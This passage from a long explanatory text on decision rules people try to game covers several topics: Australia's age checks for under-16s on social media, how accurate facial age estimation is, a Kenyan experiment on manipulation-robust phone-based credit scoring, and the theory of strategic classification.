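Inference from behaviour estimates age from account activity, such as whom people follow, when they are online and whether their friends wish them a happy fifteenth birthday. Users don't have to do anything, but the platform needs time to collect evidence. eSafety found that some platforms' models appeared to take months to flag a child's account with confidence. The method might also mistake a secondary-school teacher who follows her pupils' favourite musicians for a teenager, or a boy who only watches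 football for an adult. Outsiders cannot easily measure how often these mistakes happen, because the platform holds the data.

The Australian regulator wants platforms to combine these methods, starting with easy checks and requiring stronger evidence from anyone whose age remains in doubt.

### How far face estimates are out

NIST, the US government's standards institute, runs the main official tests of facial age estimation. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) reports the institute's test of six companies' prototype programs on about eleven million photographs from government files. The usual measure is the *mean absolute error*, the average number of years between the estimate and the true age, in either direction. The table gives this error for three of the programs on 18- to 24-year-olds.

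| Source of photographs | Dermalog | Incode | Neurotechnology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration offices | 3.3 years | 3.0 years | 3.7 years |
| Police mugshots | 3.8 years | 2.7 years | 3.6 years |
| Border crossings | 5.1 years | 4.5 years | 3.4 years |

No program was the most accurate on every type of photograph. Incode's was the most accurate of the three on mugshots but was off by four and a half years on border photographs. Border officers take these with a webcam, often at an angle or in poor light (NIST, 2026). A teenager's selfie may have the same faults, so results from well-lit office photographs probably overstate how accurate the programs are on selfies.

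Age-estimation programs have improved. On one set of visa photographs, the lowest average error fell from 4.3 years in 2014 to 3.1 in 2024. For 13- to 16-year-olds, the group that matters most for a social media age limit, the best result in October 2024 was 1.88 years, according to Biometric Update's *Yoti trumpets NIST age estimation results and testing plans*.

Accuracy also varies with sex and region of birth. In February 2026, a program from the company ROC had the lowest average error of any program for South Asian women (2.5 years), West African men (2.5) and West African women (2.9). Biometric Update's *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut* gives a margin of 0.2 years for each West African figure, so the real difference between West African men and women may be small. By May, the differences between groups were shrinking among the newest programs,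 according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*.

An age-estimation program can have the same average error for two groups and still treat them differently, because the average ignores whether each estimate is too high or too low. Suppose the program makes one group look a year and a half too old on average and another a year and a half too young, and individual estimates vary around those averages with a standard deviation of three years. Both groups have the same mean absolute error. But if the cutoff is 18, about 43 per cent of 16-year-olds in the first group pass, compared with 12 per cent in the second. Adults in the second group are also more likely to fail than adults in the first.

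### Choosing a cutoff

Even an unbiased program will pass some minors and reject some adults, and a website can reduce one error only by increasing the other. Suppose the program's age estimates are right on average and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of three years, which gives a mean absolute error of about 2.4 years, close to the better results above. A 16-year-old would then pass a cutoff of 18 whenever the estimate is at least two years too high, which would happen about 25 per cent of the time.

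The website can keep out more minors by requiring people to look older than 18. The table shows the share of people at each age who would pass.

| True age | Must look 18 | Must look 21 | Must look 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 9% | 1% | Almost none |
| 16 | 25% | 5% | 0.1% |
| 17 | 37% | 9% | 0.4% |
| 20 | 75% | 37% | 5% |
| 25 | 99% | 91% | 50% |
| 30 | Almost all | 99.9% | 95% |

With a cutoff of 21, only about 5 per cent of 16-year-olds pass, but about 63 per cent of 20-year-olds fail even though they are legally adults. With a cutoff of 25, half of all 25-year-olds fail.

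NIST tests this strictest setting as "Challenge 25". Anyone who looks under 25 has to prove their age some other way, as in a shop that sells alcohol. In the best result in May 2026, 1.7 per cent of under-age people looked 25 or older, with a margin of one percentage point. The bell curve predicts less than half a per cent even for 17-year-olds, so very large errors are probably more common in real photographs than in the example.

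The 20-year-old who fails is not shut out if she can show a document instead. She is better placed than the gay asylum seeker whose true story doesn't convince an official, because she can usually settle the matter with a passport. But she has to hand over more personal information than a 30-year-old, and the stricter the cutoff, the more young adults are in her position. (A later section discusses this cost to genuine members under the name "social burden".)

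This solution works less well for a limit of 16. Under the same assumptions, 37 per cent of children who have just turned 15 would look at least 16. Raising the cutoff to 18 would reduce that share to 16 per cent, but three-quarters of 16-year-olds would also fail the check, and few of them have a driving licence or a credit card to prove their age. Even if the software improved to an average error of 1.88 years, the best NIST result for teenagers in 2024, about a third of 15-year-olds would still pass a cutoff of 16.

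### Accounts removed and children still online

By mid-December 2025, platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million Australian accounts that they believed belonged to under-16s. They reported more than 300,000 further accounts in March 2026. According to *Under pressure from Australia* (Smalley, 2026), Meta alone had taken down over 1.5 million Facebook and Instagram accounts by November. Some of these are probably included in the 4.7 million.

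These are counts of accounts, and many children had several. Some accounts had been idle for years. Finding out how many children were affected requires asking them or their parents. eSafety surveyed 898 parents in January and February. In March and April it questioned 803 children aged 10 to 15, the same children it had questioned before the law took effect. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) reports the children's answers.

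| Measure | Before the law | After |
|---|---|---|
| Parents who say their child has an account | 49.7% | 31.3% |
| Children who say they have an account | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Children who used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |

Parents reported that more than a third of the children with accounts had lost them all, while the children themselves reported a net fall of about a fifth. The difference may partly reflect the slightly different ages and months the surveys covered, but some of the fall that parents reported may also be children who stopped telling them. Among children who had recently used social media, the share whose parents didn't know about it rose from 23 to 33 per cent after the law took effect.

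Use fell much less than account ownership. Out of every 100 children, 13 had an account before the law but not after it, and ten of those 13 kept using at least one of the platforms without an account. Another five had an account only after the law. How often children said they used social media did not change detectably.

The survey has no comparison group of children in a country without such a law. The children were also a few months older at the second interview, and social media use normally rises with age, so the law may have had a somewhat larger effect than the table suggests. Children might also hide an account from a government survey, but the law doesn't punish them, so they had less reason to do so than a Colombian family questioned about its income.

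A study in the British Medical Journal in June gave a similar impression, with 85 per cent of participants still using restricted platforms. News reports differ on the participants' ages. Stanciuc (2026), in *Australia’s teen social media ban works on paper, less so in practice*, says they were 12 to 15, whereas ABC News' *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children* (2026) gives 12 to 17. The difference matters because 16- and 17-year-olds may legally have accounts.

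### How the minors passed

Most of the children who kept accounts had not needed to fool anybody. When eSafety asked them why they still had one, half said that a platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age. They could give more than one reason:

| Reason for still having an account | Share of children |
|---|---|
| A platform had not asked for proof of age | 50.2% |
| The account listed an age of 16 or above | 37.1% |
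| An age check got the child's age wrong | 18.2% |
| The child got round a check by a trick or with someone else's ID | 12.0% |
| A parent helped | 10.9% |

Many children gave platforms a false date of birth before the law existed. Platforms had long required users to be 13, and younger children added a year or two to get in. In one of the regulator's examples, a 12-year-old gives her age as 14. Two years later she is 14, but the platform's records show her as 16, which is old enough under the new law.

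The children whose age the software misjudged may have passed as older without trying to, just by looking into the camera. One parent wrote of two children aged 15 and 13 that the system "estimated them to be over 16".

Platforms made these mistakes more likely than necessary. At least one told children who had honestly said they were under 16 that they could take an age check if they had entered the wrong age. The platform said it wanted to avoid locking out people who had made a mistake. eSafety replied that many children would obviously try the check. The platform already had the right answer for most of these children, and in some cases it replaced that answer with a wrong one from a less reliable age check.

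Some platforms also allowed ten or more attempts at the same check, although the companies that supply the technology generally recommend no more than five. If a 14-year-old had a 25 per cent chance of passing each time and the results were independent, she would have a 76 per cent chance of passing at least once in five attempts. Repeated estimates of the same face tend to be similar, so the true figure is lower, but a system that counts only the most favourable of several noisy results is still biased towards letting people in.

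Parents who tried to correct a mistake sometimes failed. Some platforms asked them to prove that they were the child's parent, for example with a lawyer's letter, but asked for less proof from someone who claimed to be a parent and vouched that a child was old enough.

Incompetence may explain some of this, but platforms lose users, and the money those users bring in, whenever a check works. The Colombian officials who processed poverty scores also had an interest in the result. A fine for weak systems is meant to offset the platforms' interest, but it can do so only if the regulator can prove its case. Meta says it has since improved its detection software and made it harder for children to register again. Australia's communications minister, Anika Wells, acknowledged progress in December but said there were still "far too many kids on social media".

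### What adults have to show

A website cannot exclude minors without also checking adults. So far, many Australians may hardly have noticed the checks, because most platforms did not check people's age at sign-up, and some intervened only when an account looked suspicious. Others logged out every Australian account holder and made them pass a check before returning. The regulator received some complaints from people who were old enough but had lost access. It did not think the problem was widespread.

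Since July 2025, adults in Britain have had to prove their age to visit pornographic sites. Many will also have to do so for social media. *UK social media ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Ofcom supported four kinds of check for the new age limit in October.

Each method reduces the user's privacy. A passport or licence reveals a name, a photograph and an exact date of birth, although the website only needs to know whether the person is old enough. If the website keeps a copy, it can connect that name to everything the user reads or watches there. Facial estimation reveals less. Hanaoka and colleagues point out that software can estimate an age without storing the picture, but the user can't confirm that a company has deleted it. Inferring age from behaviour requires no new documents or pictures, but the platform has to monitor everybody, including adults, to find the children.

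Stored identity documents can leak. In October 2025, Discord said that hackers might have obtained photographs of about 70,000 users' identity documents from a contractor. Many of those users had sent in the documents to appeal a decision about their age, so they had already failed an easier check, as an adult who looks young might.

A website can reduce these risks by leaving the check to a separate company that looks at the document and passes on only "yes" or "no", so the website never learns the user's name. The checking company must still be trustworthy, and it should not learn which website the user wants to visit.

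### Protecting children and protecting privacy

The regulators' case begins with the design of social media. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport points to endless feeds, features that encourage people to keep looking, and adults who use the platforms to groom children. The Australian regulator says a delay gives children time to develop the skills and resilience to cope with such risks. Both governments also want companies, rather than parents alone, to be responsible for keeping young children off the platforms.

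One argument for an age limit is that a common rule makes it easier for parents to refuse social media, even if many children get round the rule. A child whose parents refuse while every classmate has it is left isolated, so parents may give in to something that most of them dislike. eSafety's survey found early signs of this effect. The share of children who thought that most children their age used social media fell from 85 to 74 per cent, and the share of parents who felt pressure to conform to what other parents allowed fell from 23 to 17 per cent.

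There is little evidence yet that children are better off. Most children surveyed reported little or no change in their wellbeing, and 65 per cent thought the law had not affected them at all. Complaints to the regulator about cyberbullying and the misuse of children's intimate images did not change notably in the first two months of 2026. The regulator thinks it is too early to judge the policy, which is fair, because the limit could not have done much good when most platforms barely enforced it.

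Australia's High Court heard two challenges to the country's law in November 2026. The Digital Freedom Project, a rights group in Sydney, argued that the law takes away young people's implied constitutional freedom of political communication. Reddit raised concerns about privacy and political expression, and objected to being in the same category as the other platforms. Noah Jones, who helped start the Digital Freedom Project's case at 15, called the law a "stepping stone" to censorship. His mother told reporters that she was afraid of social media's effects on young people, but that the ban would leave them not knowing how to deal with its dangers. The rise in children using social media without their parents' knowledge gives her argument some support.

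Civil-liberties organisations such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation in the United States and the Open Rights Group in Britain are more concerned about adults. They argue that people should be able to read and speak online without identifying themselves. Anonymity matters most to people who have reason to fear exposure, such as a closeted father or an employee who criticises her company. Age checks also exclude adults who lack the right documents, who are often already poor or marginalised.

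The privacy objection becomes stronger as enforcement improves. When a platform suspects that a face check has wrongly passed a child, the Australian regulator wants it to ask for something more robust, such as a bank or identity check. That would catch more children, but some adults would also have to hand over the information that civil-liberties groups want them to be able to withhold. Lax checks intrude little on adults' privacy and keep few children out, so Australia's experience so far provides little evidence about whether strict checks would justify the loss of privacy. The regulator plans to survey the children again 12 and 24 months after the law took effect. If far fewer of them have accounts by then but they are no better off, it will be much harder to justify asking everyone else for proof of age.

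## An experiment in Kenya that paid people to look like high earners

Lenders in Kenya decide who gets a loan using apps that run in the background on a customer's phone. The apps collect data on calls, texts, movements and much else, and turn it into a credit score. Around 2018, 27 per cent of Kenyan adults owed money on one of these "digital credit" loans.

The score gives customers a reason to use their phones differently. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) describes a swindler who spent several months working out one lender's rule using 30 SIM cards, then took $30,000 from the firm in a day and vanished. Ordinary customers also think about their scores. In a survey in Kenya and Tanzania, the hope of getting a larger loan was among the top five reasons people gave for saving money in their mobile accounts.

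The researchers wanted to know how much accuracy a rule loses when people learn how it works, and whether a rule designed to account for their reactions loses less. The Colombian poverty score could not show this, because voters' demands were changing in the same years that officials learned the formula. In Kenya, the researchers could randomly choose who saw the rule.

### Three kinds of week

Financial regulations prevented the researchers from lending money to participants, so they imitated digital credit with weekly payments. The Busara Center, a research organisation in Nairobi, recruited 1,557 adults who owned smartphones. Participants answered a survey about their income and other characteristics, took a test of non-verbal reasoning and installed an app called Smart Sensing. The app recorded more than 1,000 measures of phone use, including the number of calls and the battery level.

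Every Wednesday the app offered each participant a new "challenge", which ran until the following Tuesday. Busara then paid participants in Kenyan shillings, each worth about one US cent.

In some weeks, participants received a fixed amount however they used their phones. These weeks showed the researchers people's natural behaviour.

In other weeks, the app paid for a single behaviour, such as 3 shillings for each text sent in the evening or 10 shillings for each call received during working hours. The researchers chose the behaviour and the price at random. Occasionally the price was negative, so a participant might start with 100 shillings and lose 3 for each call. These weeks showed how much people would change each behaviour for money.

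In the last phase, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app predicted that they had a high income. Other challenges rewarded people for appearing intelligent, married or skilled with technology. Some participants learned only which quality the app rewarded. Others also saw the exact rule and could move sliders to see what different behaviour would earn. One rule paid 200 shillings, minus 1 for every ten texts sent, minus 1 for every ten texts sent or received in the evening, plus 5 for every ten calls made. Someone who made 60 calls, sent 40 texts, 20 of them in the evening, and received no evening texts would get 224 shillings.

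Once people had seen the rule for a quality, they never got a challenge that hid the rule for that quality, because they might have remembered it.

The app's "guess" was a sliding score, and the payment rose with it. To measure accuracy, the researchers compared each payment with the amount the person should have received. For income, that amount was proportional to the income the person had reported in the survey, up to 1,000 shillings for roughly the top tenth of participants. For a yes-or-no quality such as being married, it was either 1,000 shillings or nothing.

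### How far a payment moves behaviour

Suppose a person naturally makes x calls a week and a rule pays β shillings for each call. In the researchers' model, changing the number of calls by d costs the person ½cd² in effort and money. The number c is the *manipulation cost* of that behaviour. Because d is squared, each extra call is more trouble than the one before. The person gains βd − ½cd² overall, which is largest when d = β/c. The number of calls therefore moves from x to

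x + β/c

A rule with several signs has a list of weights, also written β, and a matrix of costs, C. Behaviour then moves to

x + C⁻¹β

The diagonal entries of C describe how hard each behaviour is to change. The other entries describe whether changing one behaviour makes another easier or harder to change. The data were too noisy to estimate most of these, so the researchers set them to zero. Each behaviour then follows the simpler formula.

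The estimated cost was 0.035 for texts sent and 0.48 for calls made. The table applies these figures to a hypothetical person who would normally send 50 texts and make 50 calls a week. The app pays this person one shilling per text in one week and one shilling per call in another.

| | Texts sent | Calls made |
|---|---|---|
| Natural level | 50 | 50 |
| Manipulation cost (c) | 0.035 | 0.48 |
| Extra texts or calls (1/c) | 29 | 2 |
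| New level | 79 | 52 |
| Extra payment | 29 shillings | 2 shillings |
| Cost to the person | 14 shillings | 1 shilling |

The same payment changes the number of texts about 14 times as much as the number of calls. If a rule-maker treated both as equally good evidence of high earnings, they would soon be paying mostly for texts.

The formula implies that doubling the payment doubles the change in behaviour. This was roughly true in the experiment, although people reacted less to losing money than to earning it.

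### Which behaviours were cheap to change

Texts were the least costly behaviour to change. Receiving one cost almost as little as sending one (0.037), presumably because people can ask their friends to text them. Calls received were more than twice as costly to change as calls made, at 1.11. More complicated patterns cost more still, with a figure of 28 for how much a person's texting varied from one weekday to another.

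The estimated cost for average call length was about 3.1 million. Taken literally, this means that paying someone one shilling per second would lengthen their average call by less than a millionth of a second. More likely, people did not respond detectably to this payment. The researchers' method also leans towards assuming no response when the evidence is weak, so the highest cost estimates are not exact measurements.

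Even the estimates for common behaviours are uncertain. In a simpler analysis, an extra shilling per text led people to send about 25 more texts, close to the 29 in the example, but the standard error was 16. Payments for one behaviour could also affect another. When the app paid for missed incoming calls, people sent more texts, perhaps to ask their contacts to ring them.

People differed in how easily they could change their behaviour. Those who described their technical skills as advanced found it about 9 per cent easier on average. Much of the variation came from differences that the researchers could not observe. Someone at the 90th percentile of this ability could change their behaviour twice as easily as someone at the 10th.

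### Choosing weights that allow for the response

If everyone sent 29 extra texts, the rule would stay as accurate as before. The rule-maker could reduce everyone's payment by the same amount, and the differences between people would still reflect their natural behaviour. The rule becomes less accurate when one person adds 40 texts and another adds 20, because the rule-maker cannot tell this difference from a natural one.

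Suppose the ideal payment is one shilling for each call a person would naturally make, and the number of natural calls has a standard deviation of 10 across people. If the rule pays one shilling per call, half the people add 10 calls and the other half add 30, regardless of how many they would naturally make. The rule-maker can correct for the average increase but doesn't know who added more.

| Payment per call | Error from giving calls too little weight | Error from uneven manipulation | Typical total error |
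|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.5 shillings | 5 | 2.5 | 5.6 |
| 1 shilling | 0 | 10 | 10 |

A standard statistical method would pay the full shilling per call, because that fits the data from weeks without incentives perfectly. Once people respond to the incentive, this rule is no more accurate than one that ignores calls. Paying half a shilling is much more accurate than either. People then change their behaviour half as much and each extra call earns half as much, so the error from manipulation falls to a quarter, while the rule still keeps half the weight on calls. The best payment in this example is about 0.59 shillings, with a typical error of 5.4.

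The method gives less weight to signs that people can easily manipulate instead of dropping them, because they may still contain useful information. The smaller weight reduces the incentive to change a sign and limits the damage when people do.

To find the best rule for the Kenyan data, the researchers chose the weights β and the fixed payment α that made the average of this quantity as small as possible:

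(y − α − β(x + C⁻¹β))²

Here y is the ideal payment. A standard method minimises the same expression without C⁻¹β, so it assumes that nobody will respond. In the robust version, β is both the weight on each sign and the incentive to change it, so the researchers could judge any rule by the behaviour it would lead to. They did not know exactly how good each person was at changing their behaviour, so they averaged over the range of abilities they had estimated.

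The method sometimes gives more weight to a sign that people can manipulate. If a lender is looking for people who are good with technology, and such people find it easier to change their phone use, then a large change is some evidence that a person is good with technology.

### Two rules for spotting high earners

The researchers used a common method called LASSO, which keeps only the most useful signs, to produce the standard rule. They limited both kinds of rule to three signs, partly so that participants could read them on a small screen. These are the weights for income, in shillings:

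| Sign | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Each call made | +0.63 | +0.54 |
| Each text sent | −0.40 | −0.11 |
| Each text received | +0.07 | 0 |
| Each text sent or received in the evening | 0 | −0.12 |

Both rules also included a fixed payment of about 300 shillings. High earners tended to make more calls and send fewer texts. The robust rule keeps most of the weight on calls, which are harder to change, but cuts the weight on texts sent by almost three-quarters. It replaces texts received with evening texts, which were somewhat harder to manipulate.

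For income and intelligence, dropping the signs that were easiest to manipulate might have worked nearly as well as using the robust rule. The researchers used their model to predict how different rules would perform if participants knew them. For income, the typical error was $3.88 with a standard rule, $3.60 with a standard rule limited to the half of the signs that were hardest to manipulate, and $3.59 with a robust rule. For intelligence, dropping signs did not help, but the robust rule was only about one cent better than the standard one. But the simpler approach relied on the experiment's measurements of how hard each sign was to manipulate, and a rule-maker who guessed might drop the wrong signs.

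The researchers also asked 171 people, mostly online workers, to predict how Kenyans would respond to payments. The costs implied by their answers had a correlation of only 0.30 with the experimental estimates. One respondent pointed out that if the app paid by the second, he could call a friend and leave the line open all day. A robust rule based on these guesses still achieved most of the improvement for income, with a predicted error of $3.64, but none for intelligence.

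Companies often keep their rules secret and re-estimate them when people's behaviour changes. In simulations with the Kenyan data, this approach performed almost as well as the robust rule after about four rounds, but then got worse. When predicting intelligence, it eventually did worse than the original rule.

### The cost of showing the rule

People who could not see the rule often changed their behaviour in ways that did not help them. In the income challenge, they made fewer calls and sent more texts on average, the opposite of what the standard rule rewarded. These changes were small enough to be due to chance, but a similar pattern appeared across the other challenges. When the rule was hidden, 38.5 per cent of the estimated changes were in the direction that paid, compared with 75.4 per cent when participants could see it. Like job applicants who guess how an AI will score them, many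 participants may have been wrong about which behaviour the app rewarded.

The next table shows the typical error in the payments, in dollars. (This is the root mean squared error, which gives extra weight to large mistakes.)

| | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| All qualities, before any incentive | 3.66 | 3.74 |
| All qualities, rule hidden | 3.78 | 3.71 |
| All qualities, rule shown | 4.64 | 4.13 |
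| Income only, rule hidden | 3.55 | 3.53 |
| Income only, rule shown | 3.68 | 3.48 |

Before anyone had a reason to manipulate the signs, the robust rules were slightly less accurate than the standard rules, because they gave up some useful information in advance. When people could see the rules, the robust rules' error was 11 per cent smaller, a difference that chance would not easily explain.

Showing people the standard rules increased the error by 23 per cent. A lender who showed people the rules but switched to robust ones would see an increase of 9.3 per cent. Both percentages are relative to a hidden standard rule, since most lenders would be giving that up. Relative to a hidden robust rule, the increase is about 11 per cent. The standard errors are 5.9 percentage points for the first estimate and 4.2 for the second, so the true increases could be considerably larger or smaller.

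The first draft of the study was *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2018). An April 2020 revision of it gave the losses as about 23 and 8 per cent. The first figure has stayed the same, and the second has risen by about a percentage point, much less than its margin of error. According to EconPapers, the *American Economic Review* published the study in 2026, as *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026). Its online appendix lists the same errors for hidden and visible rules as the table above.

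The loss was much smaller for income than for the other qualities. Showing people the standard income rule increased its error by less than 4 per cent, and the robust income rule was slightly more accurate when they could see it. Each figure comes from fewer than 100 weekly results, so the differences may well be due to chance. Most of the 23 per cent must come from the other challenges. One of them rewarded people for looking as if they had sent many texts in their first week, and any rule for that quality would probably rely on texting, the easiest behaviour to change.

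The researchers' model predicted the robust rules' performance well but overestimated the error of the standard ones. When people could see the standard rules, it predicted a typical error of $7.78, but the actual figure was $4.64. For the robust rules it predicted $4.02, and the actual figure was $4.13. Björkegren and colleagues suggest that the method works mainly by avoiding rules that are easy to exploit and may not need precise estimates of the costs. The fairly good results for income with guessed costs support this.

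Some participants had earlier been paid for the same behaviours that appeared in the final rules, which might have taught them how to respond. With these people excluded, the robust rules still had smaller errors than the standard ones when participants could see the rules ($4.11 against $4.68). But errors were larger when the rules were hidden, at $4.41 for the robust rules and $5.12 for the standard ones, so disclosure no longer appeared to reduce accuracy. This may be due to chance, as the hidden-rule figures in this smaller group are very imprecise. Still, the evidence that robust rules work better when people can see them is firmer than the estimate of how much accuracy is lost through disclosure.

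### From an experiment to real lending

Phone use explained less than 3 per cent of the differences in participants' incomes, so using it makes the typical error only about 1.3 per cent smaller than it would be if everyone received the same payment. Björkegren and colleagues think the relationship was weak because there were few participants, they were fairly similar, and the study observed each of them only briefly. A lender with years of repayment records might have much better information, and so lose more when borrowers manipulate it, but it might also have signs that are harder to manipulate. The experiment cannot show which would matter more.

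The researchers also chose qualities for which the standard and robust rules differed enough to make a useful comparison. They acknowledge that this favours qualities whose rules are sensitive to manipulation. The damage from showing a standard rule and the benefit of a robust one are therefore probably both larger than they would be for randomly chosen qualities.

Payments averaged between $3 and $4 a week in the challenges with visible rules. These sums were not trivial, since a typical digital loan in Kenya at the time was $4.80, and participants did not have to pay the money back. But each challenge lasted less than a week, and the final phase lasted only eight weeks, with a break for Christmas. Nobody had months to study one rule, as the swindler with the SIM cards did, or much reason to sell advice on how to beat it. With more time, people might find easier ways to change their behaviour,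 and the experiment's estimates of how hard this is would then be too high. The robust rule would put too much weight on some signs, and the researchers would have to measure the difficulty again.

A server failure stopped the app from recording behaviour in the middle of one week, so the researchers left that week out. A coding error slightly distorted the range of abilities they used to calculate most of the robust rules, but they estimate that the typical rule they used still offered 90 per cent of the improvement expected from the corrected version. The results cover only weeks in which people accepted the challenge and uploaded their data. About 970 people were still active in January 2020, and people who stayed may have been more interested in earning money from the app than those who left.

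Making more calls does not raise anyone's income, so the experiment could produce manipulation but hardly any real change in income. In other settings, the behavior used as a sign may affect the quality that the rule-maker cares about. For example, a customer who saves money in her mobile account to get a larger loan may also become better able to repay it. The Kenyan model leaves out such effects, so it would treat her extra savings as manipulation and might reduce the reward for them, even though the lender and the borrower could both be better off if she saved more.

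## Designing a decision rule when people will respond to it

The researchers in Kenya could find out how people would react to a rule by paying them. Most rule-makers have to choose a rule without such an experiment, and the theory of strategic classification is meant to help them. Most of its results are mathematical proofs, which show what follows if people respond in a certain way but not whether they do.

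*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) sets out the standard model as a game with two moves. The rule-maker, called Jury, publishes a rule. The applicant, called Contestant, sees it and changes his features if acceptance is worth more to him than the effort or money needed to get it. Jury wants the rule to classify people correctly according to their original features. For example, children from homes with many books tend to do well at school, but if a school chose pupils on this basis, parents could fill their homes with books that nobody reads.

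### A cutoff that people can reach

Suppose a college admits students by a test score. Only applicants who would score at least 60 without coaching can cope with the course. A place is worth £10,000 to every applicant. Coaching teaches only test tricks and costs £1,000 for each point it adds. There are 1,000 applicants, ten at each whole score from 0 to 99 before any coaching, so 400 can cope with the course.

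If the cutoff is 60, anyone who starts at 50 or above can reach it by spending no more than the place is worth. (Someone at exactly 50 breaks even; assume he pays.) The college therefore admits 100 unsuitable students. If it foresees this, it can set the cutoff at 70. An applicant at 59 would then need £11,000 of coaching and gives up, while one at 60 needs £10,000, breaks even and pays, so the college admits exactly the students it wanted.

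Applicants spend a total of £550,000 on coaching with either cutoff. All of that spending is by unsuitable applicants when the cutoff is 60 and by suitable applicants when it is 70.

In this example, the college knows everyone's costs and the true standard. Hardt and colleagues proved that it can do nearly as well by learning from examples if the cost of a change has a simple form, such as the price of the extra books. They also proved that, for costs in general, even finding a roughly optimal rule is NP-hard, so no fast method is known that always works. They tested their approach on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, where it did better than a standard classifier even when spammers gamed it only a little. The reviews were real, but the researchers had to model what it would cost spammers to change them.

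### What accuracy costs genuine members

Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, gave the suitable applicants' expense a name. The *social burden* of a rule is the average amount that genuine members would have to spend for the rule to accept them. In the college example, it rises with the cutoff:

| Cutoff | Unsuitable students admitted | Suitable students rejected | Social burden |
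|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 100 | 0 | £0 |
| 65 | 50 | 0 | £375 |
| 70 | 0 | 0 | £1,375 |
| 75 | 0 | 50 | £3,000 |

The average covers all 400 suitable applicants, including those who need no coaching. It also includes the amount an applicant would have to pay even if she decides against paying it, as those at 60 to 64 do when the cutoff is 75.

Milli and colleagues proved that this trade-off is general. Suppose a rule-maker starts with the rule that would be most accurate if people didn't respond to it. When people do respond, switching to a more accurate rule must increase the social burden. The proof assumes that stronger signs of suitability are always harder to acquire, and it compares only rules that use the same information. If the college found a sign that suitable students already had and others could not buy, it could become more accurate without making anyone pay for coaching.

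A cutoff above 70 is worse for both the college and the suitable applicants, but between 60 and 70 the college has to weigh accuracy against the burden on suitable applicants. Milli and colleagues give the example of an aid organisation after a natural disaster. The people in need are the least able to prove it, which favours a lenient rule, but each false claim uses up aid that somebody else needs. Milli and colleagues recommend an intermediate cutoff. Websites that check age face a similar choice when they decide how old a visitor must look.

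### When one group pays more

A second group of 1,000 applicants has the same scores, but each point costs them £2,000 because they have to give up paid work to attend coaching. They will pay for at most five points. With a cutoff of 70, those who score 60 to 64 are suitable but are not accepted, because they would need at least six.

| Cutoff | Unsuitable students admitted from the first group | Suitable students rejected from the second group |
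|---|---|---|
| 65 | 50 | 0 |
| 67 | 30 | 20 |
| 70 | 0 | 50 |

Each of these cutoffs produces 50 mistakes, so the college can only choose who benefits or suffers from them. Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018), in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, proved that this pattern holds much more widely. When one group can change its signs more easily, any sensible rule wrongly accepts only members of that group and wrongly rejects only members of the other. The college could avoid this by setting a cutoff of 70 for the first group and 65 for the second, but rule-makers can rarely treat groups differently, especially when the law protects the characteristic that divides them.

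The second group also has twice the social burden, and the gap grows with the cutoff, from £375 at 65 to £1,375 at 70. Milli and colleagues proved that the gap can also grow when everyone pays the same price but genuine members of one group start with weaker signs. For example, an employer may treat grammatical mistakes as evidence of carelessness, but a careful applicant who learned English late will make more of them.

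The researchers looked for this second kind of disadvantage in 301,536 American credit scores. Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who did, so a higher cutoff would require more Black borrowers to raise their scores, or to raise them further. The scores and repayments were real, but the researchers assumed the cost of each added point. The data therefore support the claim that the two groups start with different scores better than they support any estimate of what borrowers spend to raise them.

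Hu and colleagues proved that paying part of the second group's costs can leave both groups worse off. For example, the college might set a cutoff of 65 because it dislikes rejecting suitable students. If it then pays half the second group's coaching fees, everyone pays £1,000 a point, and the college raises the cutoff to 70 because it would make no mistakes there. A second-group applicant at 62 used to need three points at £2,000 each and now needs eight at £1,000, so she pays £8,000 instead of £6,000. One at 66, who used to pay nothing, now pays £4,000. The college is better off, but no applicant in either group gains.

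This subsidy paid for test tricks, but *To Give or Not to Give?* (2025) considers subsidies that make real improvement cheaper and leave the cost of manipulation unchanged. In its model, large enough subsidies of this kind reduce the difference between groups in how many people improve. The college would therefore do better to pay for teaching than for coaching, if it can distinguish them.

### Rewarding useful effort

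If people could not affect how a rule judged them, they could not game it, but the rule would also give them no reason to improve. In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) asked when a rule can make useful effort the best choice for the person being judged.

Their main example is a teacher who marks a test and homework. Students can study, cheat on the test or copy the homework, and the teacher sees only the marks. Suppose an hour of studying adds two points to each mark, an hour of cheating adds three points to the test mark, and an hour of copying adds three points to the homework mark.

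| Weight on the test | An hour of studying adds | An hour of cheating adds | An hour of copying adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 50% | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0% | 2 | 0 | 3 |

Students gain more from dishonesty than from studying if only one mark counts, but more from studying if both count equally, even though studying is never the fastest way to improve either mark on its own. In this example, any weight on the test between a third and two-thirds makes studying the better choice.

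If cheating and copying each added five points an hour, no weights would make studying the best choice. A student could replace an hour of studying with 24 minutes each of cheating and copying, get the same two marks and have 12 minutes left over. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that if a student cannot get the same marks by replacing the desired effort with less effort of other kinds, some weighted sum of the marks will make the desired effort the best choice. If no weighted sum works, a more complicated formula won't work either.

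A teacher could make studying more attractive by adding another assignment that tests the same knowledge but would require a different method of cheating. To do this, she has to know in advance how studying and cheating affect each mark.

Rules can also discourage useful behaviour. Kleinberg and Raghavan cite the political scientist Virginia Eubanks's argument about software that assesses the risk to children in a family. If the software counts the use of food stamps or public housing as a warning sign, parents may avoid help that their children need.

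### Why improvement requires causal knowledge

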